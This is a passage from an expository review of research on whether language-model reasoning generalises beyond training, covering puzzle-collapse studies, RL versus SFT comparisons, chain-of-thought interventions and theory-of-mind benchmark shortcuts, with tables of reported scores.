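Even so, not every kind of reasoning extends beyond its training range. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to answer questions about stories in which objects change hands. They varied the number of steps and the amount of distracting detail, and used RL to reward correct steps as well as correct answers. Outside the range covered by RL, the model kept roughly 50% to 70% of its gains in three kinds of reasoning, including tracking an object forward through events.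 But when it had to work backwards to a missing event outside that range, it did worse than before RL. A question counted as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeded, so unlucky single attempts alone don't explain the decline.

None of these experiments included a direct-answering model trained with RL, and none used PITA's pigeonhole problems. They show that reasoning learned through RL can work at lengths far beyond those in training, but they don't show whether it would have beaten direct answering where the PITA proof models lost to it.

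### When the parts work but the whole fails

Small errors accumulate over a long chain of steps, even if each step is no harder than in a short chain. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested whether this explains failures on longer problems. They trained small networks to write the shortest path between two points on a map as a series of compass directions. The networks wrote no separate reasoning, but a path is itself a chain of steps. On new maps, the networks succeeded more than 90% of the time when the paths were no longer than those in training.

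The researchers then split longer paths into halves no longer than the paths in training and tested the networks on each half separately.

| Length of path | Both halves right | Whole right, if both halves were | Whole right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 moves | 84.6% | 81.1% | 77.4% |
| 31–40 moves | 79.6% | 58.9% | 53.0% |

The network failed on about 41% of the longest paths whose two halves it could solve separately. If errors merely accumulated, it would have solved nearly all of them. The halves themselves became only slightly harder, so most of the decline came from the difficulty of staying on the correct path for longer. RL made training more stable, but it didn't beat the best SFT result, and the pattern of errors was similar.

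*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a related weakness in small networks trained on move-by-move puzzles. RL led them to consider more alternatives at each point but hardly changed their maximum search depth, and they still struggled with puzzles that took more than five moves to solve.

RL can also train a model to persist with a bad start. *Re²* (2026) found that under a standard RL method, wrong reasoning was noticeably longer than correct reasoning, because many failed attempts kept extending or patching a flawed beginning. The paper's alternative trains the model to abandon an unpromising attempt and start over. With that option, correct, wrong and abandoned attempts were similar in length.

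## Harder puzzles and unfamiliar formats given to finished models

Unlike the logic experiments, many tests take a finished model and change only the task. Experimenters can then easily turn thinking on and off, but they rarely know what the model saw in training, so they can't say how unfamiliar the model is with a harder task.

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which found that thinking helped on puzzles of medium difficulty but brought little or no benefit on easy ones. Every model failed on the hardest puzzles. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the result as further evidence that reasoning models don't reason reliably beyond what they were trained on. Critics of the test replied that it had mostly measured how long a list a model could write.

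### Four puzzles of rising difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, but those are separate networks that also differ in training.

Each puzzle has a size *n* that the experimenters can raise without changing the basic rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers must swap sides along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver must turn one arrangement of stacked blocks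 into another. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move they listed.

On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. Claude often found the right solution early in its reasoning and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the thinking models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the thinking models reached zero at somewhat larger sizes.

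The amount of thinking grew with the size of the puzzle at first, but near the point of collapse it unexpectedly began to shrink, although the models had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

### How fast the answer grows

To move *n* disks in the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must first move the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then move the largest disk, then put the others back on top of it. The number of moves *M* therefore follows

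M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disk roughly doubles the list. The table assumes ten tokens per move, and its last column shows how often a solver would finish without an error if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
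| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

The method is the same for 3 disks and for 15, so a steep fall in the score doesn't by itself mean that a model has lost the method. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They expect a model that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, and treat an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching. But their paper also contains the formula used for the last column, and under that formula the score of a solver of constant skill falls from 77% to 2% when four disks are added.

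But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results either, because something about the larger puzzles made even Claude's early moves less reliable. Claude solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time. If that means 95% of the time, the same error rate per move would make only about 6% of attempts on 8 disks go wrong within the first 40 moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that failures on 8 disks typically came at around move 40. Claude also made its first error before move 50 on 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 on 10 disks.

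### Objections and replies

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected, among other things, that long answers run into output limits. At ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks, where the list takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen concedes this in a corrected version and argues instead that models stop early to avoid writing too much. In another user's replication, one model wrote that it would stop there because the pattern continued.

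Later work partly supports this second version. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and no answer was cut off, so a hard limit on output length doesn't explain the failures in that setting. *Lost in Context* (2026) sorts failures on the same puzzle into those due to a lack of capability and those due to "context anxiety" (roughly, cutting work short as if running out of room). Context anxiety accounted for 73% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% of those of DeepSeek-R1, the two thinking models at the centre of Apple's study. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 11%. These shares don't show which model failed more often, but they suggest that much of the original collapse came from a habit that developers could change.

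Another objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat with *k* places can carry *n* pairs across only if *k* is at least 4 or *n* is at most 2*k* − 1. Apple's boat had three places for the larger puzzles, so it could carry at most five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves. The length of the solution can't explain that, because Claude could list 31 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, in which case the models failed because the problem was unfamiliar.

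Lawsen also notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find.

The last dispute concerns code. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little understanding. That is a fair point about the Tower of Hanoi. But in their follow-up, they put the full algorithm in the prompt for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Supplying the method should have helped if that was all the models lacked. On these two puzzles, then, the evidence from both sides suggests that the models have trouble carrying out a long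 procedure.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied this problem in *LEAD*. They gave newer models the solution strategy for the same two puzzles but no tools. A program asked for one move at a time and showed the model only the current position. This usually worked better than asking for the whole list of moves at once.

On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no more than 8% of its answers wrong at any step. Majority voting can correct occasional errors like these. If three independent answers are each wrong 8% of the time, and the wrong ones agree, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time, and more votes lower this further. On Checker Jumping, most steps were nearly free of errors, but at a few positions the models were wrong more than half the time. Voting increases the error rate at those positions. Under the same assumptions,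 if each answer is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. The hard positions also differed from model to model, so the puzzle's difficulty alone doesn't explain them.

Pushkin and Abbé had the model write out eight moves ahead whenever its single-move answers disagreed, then combined votes from overlapping sequences. A wrong move often leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which the model can then correct. With this help, GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers a side, which take 323 moves. The models in Apple's study had no such help and collapsed at around four a side, or 24 moves. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, but they do show that 24 moves was not a fixed limit.

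Reasoning itself helps models carry out the steps of a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many simple look-up-and-combine steps a model could complete in one response. Models that answered directly struggled to chain more than a few, and writing out the reasoning raised the number considerably. But reasoning in text can still be much less accurate than using tools. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on tracking an arrangement as it changed. They scored between 17% and 42% with reasoning alone, and between 76% and 94% with tools. Further training on reasoning of the ideal length added less than three percentage points.

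The collapse points Apple found no longer apply, but models from late 2025 and early 2026 had their own. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, three of them from Apple's set of four. Accuracy was high on small versions but fell sharply past a certain size, which varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Stronger models have since replaced these, and they may fail only on much larger puzzles.

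*TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on 125 interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved only some of the four models tested at both settings. Across all ten, the stronger models didn't think more overall, but they spent a larger share of their thinking on the hardest quarter of the tasks. Weaker models thought almost as long about the easiest tasks as the hardest. Apple saw effort shrink as puzzles got harder, the opposite of what the stronger models did here, so its observation may describe a weakness of certain models rather than of thinking in general.

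### Models that know only a few letter puzzles

Researchers can know exactly how unfamiliar a task is to a model if they train the model from scratch. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using strings of letters and two operations. One operation shifts each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in turn, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer.

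The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers later repeated the tests on two pretrained models after supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The table shows the share of responses in which every step was correct.

| Operations in the test | Trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations seen in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.5% | 0.01% |
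| One familiar, one new | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained only on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. The two pretrained models, after training on two-step problems, failed on both one-step and three-step problems. Changes in format, made by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question, lowered accuracy more gradually, and insertions usually did the most harm.

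Models sometimes reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning. Suppose a model has only ever seen letters replaced first and moved second, and is given ABCD with the order reversed. The correct steps are ABCD, BCDA, OPQN. The model instead follows the order it learned, ABCD, NOPQ, OPQN, and gets the right answer despite the wrong intermediate string. Zhao and colleagues found that all the answers were right in this case, though none of the reasoning was. When they introduced another operation for which the order mattered, the answers failed too.

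The paper concludes that reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. I would say only that a model trained solely on four-letter strings has no evidence that strings can have other lengths, just as the card-game models had no evidence that a king's value could change. More varied training made a large difference for the card-game models, and here a very small amount of variety was enough. When the researchers added examples of a previously unseen combination, about 0.015% of the data was enough for the models to learn it quickly.

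The tests on Llama and Qwen show that pretraining doesn't prevent this kind of failure after narrow SFT. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning learned from a wide range of problems or through RL, because the letter puzzles were new to both models and the SFT examples all had the same rigid form. The reported scores are also all for models that write out the steps. Direct answering might have failed just as completely, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is more robust.

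Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. If *B* is the largest possible loss on any problem and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data

This is an upper bound on the loss, so it allows failure on unfamiliar problems but doesn't predict it. When the test problems never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible loss. The proof doesn't use the fact that the model reasons, so the same bound holds for direct answering.

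Slight changes in format remain a concern for far larger models. Levytam (2026) reports in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* that Google DeepMind released a benchmark in November 2026 to check whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or slightly altered.

### Tampering with the reasoning

The first section's calculation of how errors build up over twenty steps relies on the assumption that one wrong step ruins the answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested that assumption by putting errors into models' reasoning. They collected 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters could all solve. They stopped each model's reasoning at one of five points, changed it, and let the model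 continue from there eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were right.

The changes included a correct step by another model, random characters, a paragraph of Wikipedia, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of an unrelated chain of reasoning. Most models recovered almost every time. One model, given a passage about slavery in the middle of a number problem, wrote that this had nothing to do with its two-digit number and resumed solving the problem. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the altered reasoning, and hardly at all on which model had started it. QwQ-32B, one of the largest models, reached the robust standard on 97% of problems when it continued the smallest model's reasoning,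 while the smallest model reached it on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's.

The Wikipedia paragraph also lengthened the remaining reasoning, by 53% in the least affected model and by 665% in the smallest model.

Paraphrasing was the most consistently harmful change. When another model reworded the reasoning so far, keeping its meaning, accuracy fell more than after wrong steps or false facts. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". These normally made up about 15% of sentences, but only about 8% of those the models wrote after the paraphrase. The reasoning became about 60% shorter in three models but grew to more than three times its length in two others. Adding "Wait" immediately after a change improved recovery on the logic problems, usually by less than three points, but by as much as 20 when the change was an early switch to an unrelated topic.

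Doubt may not be the whole explanation. The paraphrase rewrote everything up to the chosen point, while the other changes affected only the latest step, so the paraphrase gave the models more altered text to deal with.

This is good evidence that a model can recover from a wrong step. Unlike the PITA proof models, which had seen no mistakes in training, these models learned through RL or from the output of RL-trained models, and such reasoning contains many corrections. However, the inserted errors were easier to catch than natural ones, because the model hadn't made them itself and had already solved every problem. A model may fail to catch its own error when it checks its work on a problem near the limit of its ability.

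### What ordinary benchmarks miss

Most claims about RL rest on benchmarks whose test questions resemble the training questions. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how informative such benchmarks are. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both copies the test. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

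| Benchmark | Starting model | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | SFT on training questions, answers only | SFT on training questions, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 23.6% | 42.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 19.7% | 75.4% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 12.6% | 23.5% |
| HeadQA (health care) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 12.8% | 35.5% |

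Models trained with RL scored almost the same whether or not they had trained on the test questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalisation from a good fit to one kind of question. The result could also be read more favourably, because a model that had learned the general skill would score the same either way. RL may also be poor at memorising, since a right-or-wrong reward conveys little about any particular answer.

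SFT made the model worse on all four benchmarks, but much less so when the training examples included reasoning. As in the card games, the smaller drop could come from the training or from the reasoning the model wrote during the test.

Harder tests did expose weaknesses. When the researchers trained models on one difficulty level of MATH at a time, those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones, while those trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones. Average scores over all levels hid this difference because they were nearly the same.

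Chen and colleagues also trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on sets increasingly distant in meaning from those problems. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 7.25 points above its starting model on the nearest set and 2.5 points below it on the farthest. The three-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each set had only 80 problems, so the losses amount to two or three problems. The steady decline from near to far is more convincing than the claim that RL did harm on the farthest set.

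The problems in the last test changed a rule of mathematics. One put addition before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%, and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the printed example, the model ignores the new rule. Both models reasoned before answering, so reasoning didn't ensure that they used a rule stated in the question. But Chen and colleagues tested only the RL-trained models on these problems, and the starting models may have ignored the new rules just as often.

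## Questions about what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Researchers test it in language models with short stories and questions about the characters. Two teams used RL to train the same seven-billion-parameter model to reason about such stories, and reached opposite conclusions about whether the skill carries over to new tests. Differences in their training stories probably explain much of the disagreement, because a model can answer many questions in some popular collections with simple rules that ignore the characters' beliefs. A third team found that an already trained model coped better with altered stories when it reasoned before answering.

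### Sally, Anne and the marble

The best-known test is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for the marble when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. The question is first-order because it is about what one person believes. A second-order question is about what one person thinks another believes, and some tests include questions up to the fourth order.

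A model can get the answer by tracking what Sally saw. It can also follow the rule of naming the place where the object was when the person in the question left. The rule gives the basket here, but it would also, wrongly, give the basket if Anne had phoned Sally about the move. If the stories never include cases like this, you can't tell from the score which method the model used.

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules, which they call shortcuts, in eight collections of stories. They gave a language model a sample of questions with answers, asked it to propose rules, and ran each rule as a small program on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted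 the right answer. Four of the eight collections had shortcuts.

| Collection | Examples of rules | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Where the object was when the first person named in the question left | 95% (99% for third and fourth order) |
| ExploreToM | The only room mentioned, or the last container mentioned | 87% |
| ToMi | The last container for "really" or "now", the first for "beginning" | 75% |
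| FANToM | "Yes" if the person's name appears in the relevant passage | 85% of the questions it applies to |

Some of these rules are sound. If a question asks where an apple really is, the answer should be the last container. The ToMi result therefore mainly shows that many of ToMi's questions aren't about beliefs. The Hi-ToM rule is more troubling because it works best on the questions that are supposed to need the most reasoning about other minds.

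### Gains that stayed in the training tests

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used RL to train seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, covering the question collections Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM separately and in every combination. All seven reasoned before answering, and none was trained on a fourth collection, OpenToM.

| Tested on | Starting model, with reasoning | After RL |
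|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 44.4% | 82.9% (trained on Hi-ToM alone) |
| FANToM | 27.0% | 91.5% (trained on FANToM alone) |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% (trained on ExploreToM alone) |
| OpenToM | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% (all seven models) |

The OpenToM test had about 600 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about two points, so none of the seven models clearly gained or lost there. Some did get worse on other tests. The model trained only on ExploreToM, for example, fell to 14.5% on FANToM and 37.1% on Hi-ToM. Gains also failed to carry over to a new question format. The model trained on FANToM answered over 90% of its usual questions correctly, but it scored only 40.9% when it had to list everyone who knew a fact, slightly below the starting model's 43.0%.

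The Hi-ToM scores show how a shortcut can look like generalisation. One model trained on first-, second- and third-order questions.

| Order of question | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Trained on the first three orders | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The trained model did best on the fourth-order questions, which it was never trained on. A model that tracked nested beliefs should do worst on these, but one that used the shortcut would do best on them, because the shortcut is right 99% of the time on the highest orders.

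*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a similar jump on fourth-order questions, even in a model with half a billion parameters. SFT on answers alone did about as well as RL with thinking. In the smaller models, the reasoning also shrank during RL. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, so written reasoning can't have contributed much to the gain.

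### The same training with and without thinking

Sarangi and Salam trained no model to answer directly, so their results don't show whether thinking made the learning more or less narrow. Zhong and colleagues used RL with thinking, RL without it, and SFT on answers alone, mainly on collections that had passed their shortcut check. These included OpenToM and ToMATO, a set of conversations. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent.

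| Trained on | Tested on | Start | RL, thinking | RL, direct | SFT, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4 | 89.1 | 78.7 | 83.1 |
| ToMATO | ToMATO | 67.5 | 90.0 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| ExploreToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 35.3 | 34.0 | 34.2 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 70.4 | – | 56.8 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 71.0 | – | 63.5 |
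| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.7 | 74.3 | – | 65.3 |

When tested in-domain, RL with thinking clearly beat direct RL on OpenToM and narrowly beat it on ToMATO. Only one out-of-domain test included both methods, with training on ExploreToM and testing on Hi-ToM. They finished 1.3 points apart, both well below the starting model. On the same test with a three-billion-parameter model, direct RL led by 0.7 points. Zhong and colleagues left direct RL out of the transfer tests for models trained on clean data, so their evidence that thinking helps RL on clean data is all in-domain.

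Over half of the OpenToM gap comes from questions about whether a character would feel positive, negative or neutral about an event. Direct RL left the score on these questions at 36%, where it started, while RL with thinking raised it to 76%. Excluding these questions, the average is 91.3% with thinking and 85.8% with direct RL. SFT reached 65% on them, so a model can learn to answer many of them without writing anything first. Direct RL may have failed because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score the same. A model that answers immediately may give the same answer eight times, whereas reasoning leads it to different answers that the algorithm can compare. If so, thinking helps by adding variety during training, in addition to any help at test time.

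Thinking RL also transferred better than SFT from OpenToM to both other collections. The gain on ExploreToM is weaker evidence of belief tracking, because most of its questions can be answered with two simple rules. On ToMATO, the gain over the starting model was only 2.9 points. Reasoning at test time could account for a gain of this size if Zhong and colleagues' starting model answered directly, since letting the untrained model reason raised its OpenToM score from 55.3% to 59.2% in Sarangi and Salam's tests. SFT's loss of almost 11 points is harder to dismiss, but those models were trained only on answers. In the card games, adding reasoning to SFT's examples removed most of its disadvantage, and nobody tried that with these belief questions.

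The advantage over SFT also varies with the size of the model and the type of reasoning. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models on each of four collections and tested them in-domain, on the same collection. On location questions from OpenToM, thinking RL beat SFT by 3.4 points with seven billion parameters but lost by 16 with 1.5 billion. Averaged over all models and collections, thinking RL scored 67.0% and SFT 66.7%. RL averaged 74.2% when the model had to write one short if-then rule before answering, for example that if Noor thinks there is oat milk in the pitcher, she will make the latte from it. These rules took about half as many tokens as free reasoning.

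### Changing the story

Zhong and colleagues also tested their models on stories with small edits that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". On OpenToM, accuracy fell from 89.1% on the original stories to 81.2% on the edited ones for models trained with thinking RL, and from 83.1% to 66.0% for models trained with SFT.

Accuracy only sets limits on how often a model got both versions of a story right. If it answers a share *a* of the originals and *b* of the edited stories correctly, it must get both right in at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the pairs. For thinking RL, that is at least 0.891 + 0.812 − 1, or about 70% of all pairs, which is 79% of the originals it solved. For SFT, the same calculation gives at least 59%, and the figure can't exceed 79% because SFT solved too few edited stories. Even in the case most favourable to SFT, the two were about level.

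The opposite test moves the stories from homes to hospitals, museums and airports without changing their logic, so the answer should stay the same. Models trained with thinking RL lost 0.9 points on average, while those trained with SFT lost 7.2. Lu and colleagues found no such difference when they tested models on ExploreToM stories rewritten as fuller narratives. Their seven-billion-parameter model lost about 17 points after thinking RL and 18 after SFT. They had trained on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM, which both have shortcuts, so reasoning may give little protection against rewording when models can answer the training questions without reasoning.

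### Thinking on and off in finished models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but still fail when the tests are changed in simple ways. An early critique, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), made this problem well known. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. Tomer Ullman, who wrote the critique, made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 passed the original tests but, after changes like this one, often still answered as if the person held the false belief.

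Researchers at Leiden University wrote new stories with changes of this kind for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, because models might have seen the old ones in training. They tested Claude on the new stories with thinking on and off. Claude scored perfectly on the ordinary Sally-Anne stories in both modes. On 14 questions about seven altered stories, it earned 71% of the available points with thinking and 50% without.

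In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it, and then reads "nike shoes" on the label. Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. Such corrections earned half a mark. Except in two of the stories, that was Claude's lowest score on any question it answered without reasoning first. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions already within their ability, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind.

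Claude scored zero on the other two stories in both modes. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower as soon as he returns. With thinking on, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers suggest that the model would have to picture the scene to answer correctly. The story also states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which makes the usual answer seem more plausible.

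Reasoning can make a model more likely to attribute false beliefs to people whose beliefs are true. The Leiden paper includes another team's results for OpenAI's o3-mini on reworded ToMi stories. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score from 62.5% to 99.5% when a character had a false belief, but lowered it from 65.5% to 28.5% when the belief was true. The average stayed at 64.0%. OpenAI's o1 didn't show this trade-off, and its score on true beliefs rose with effort.

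Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* that switching on thinking in hybrid models had mixed effects. On Hi-ToM, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 55.8% to 48.1% but raised Qwen3-32B's from 58.6% to 68.0%. Both models did slightly worse on ToMATO and slightly better on a third test. Gong and colleagues blame overlong reasoning for the lower scores, but they also limited output to 2,048 tokens where they could. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, very roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so some may have occurred because the limit cut off the answer. Stopping Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score to 70.6%, which fits either explanation.

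### Why the conclusions differ

| | Sarangi and Salam | Zhong and colleagues | *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Claude, size not public |
| Training in the study | RL on three collections with shortcuts | RL and SFT, mostly on collections that passed a shortcut check | None |
| Main shift | New collections, formats and orders | New collections, settings and orders; reversed answers | Details that change what a character knows |
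| Thinking compared with direct answering | Only before training | In training and test together | At test only |
| Conclusion | The skill doesn't carry over | The skill carries over | Answers become steadier |

The two training studies seem to disagree more because of their choice of stories than because of differences in RL algorithm, amount of data or length of training. Model size can't explain the disagreement. When both teams trained with thinking on ExploreToM and tested on Hi-ToM, they got nearly the same result. Scores fell from 44.4% to 37.1% for Sarangi and Salam, and from 43.6% to 35.3% for Zhong and colleagues. The positive results came from training on OpenToM and the other collections that passed the check.

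Shortcuts are the most likely reason, but the collections differ in other ways. For example, OpenToM includes questions about attitudes as well as locations, and that variety could help by itself. A stronger test would be to train models on two versions of the same stories, one with the shortcut and one without. Passing the check means only that the search found no strong rule, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some may remain.

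The Claude result is compatible with the other two because it addresses a different question. Turning on thinking changes what a trained model writes during the test and can make it use an ability more consistently, but this can't show whether RL on one set of stories teaches a skill that works on a different set.

Even a skill that carries over need not be specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies components in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track when a representation no longer matches the world. These components responded in much the same way to an outdated photograph as to Sally's outdated belief. Such a mechanism could work in many kinds of stories, unlike a rule about the last container. The researchers leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

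## Image tasks and chat, trained with and without thinking

The experiments on beliefs included only one out-of-domain comparison between RL with thinking and RL without it. Researchers who train models on images have made many more. In most of these comparisons, direct answering did as well as thinking or better, including on categories and collections of images that the models hadn't trained on. Thinking did better when models were trained on chat, but mostly just on chat tasks.

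### Naming the object in a picture

In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that accepts images, to classify photographs. Each prompt contained a photo and a list of names, such as car models or types of flower, and the model had to choose one name. It was trained on only four photos per class, without SFT first.

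The thinking version had to write its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its answer inside another. It earned one point for the format and one for a correct answer. The prompt for the direct version ended with "Please directly output the answer", and this version earned one point only if its whole output matched the correct name exactly, so it would have earned nothing if it had included any reasoning.

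The researchers trained on some of the classes in each of 11 collections, then tested on those classes and on the remaining ones.

| Average accuracy | Classes in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.1% | 66.3% |
| SFT on the names | 67.4% | 70.7% |
| RL with thinking | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| RL, direct | 83.4% | 81.9% |

Direct RL scored higher than thinking on the new classes in all 11 collections. More than a third of the average gap came from car models, where direct RL scored 87.0% and thinking 75.7%. Without car models, the average gap is 1.9 points. The team used a single random seed, so the smallest differences mean little, but chance would rarely produce the same winner 11 times. Both versions did much better on new classes than the starting model, so neither had merely memorised names. The starting model has only one score, so it isn't possible to measure how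 much each version gained in its own mode.

In a further test, models trained with thinking on one collection were told to answer directly. On that collection they always did better with thinking, but on others they often did better without it. As with the block-pushing robot, written reasoning helped most on tasks the model had practised.

Li and colleagues also trained models on spatial questions, puzzles and mathematics. The middle column below shows results for the thinking model when they tested it with an empty thinking section.

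| Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy | Thinking in training and test | Thinking in training only | Direct throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions | 80.4% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Visual puzzles, as in training | 66.6% | 76.9% | 80.7% |
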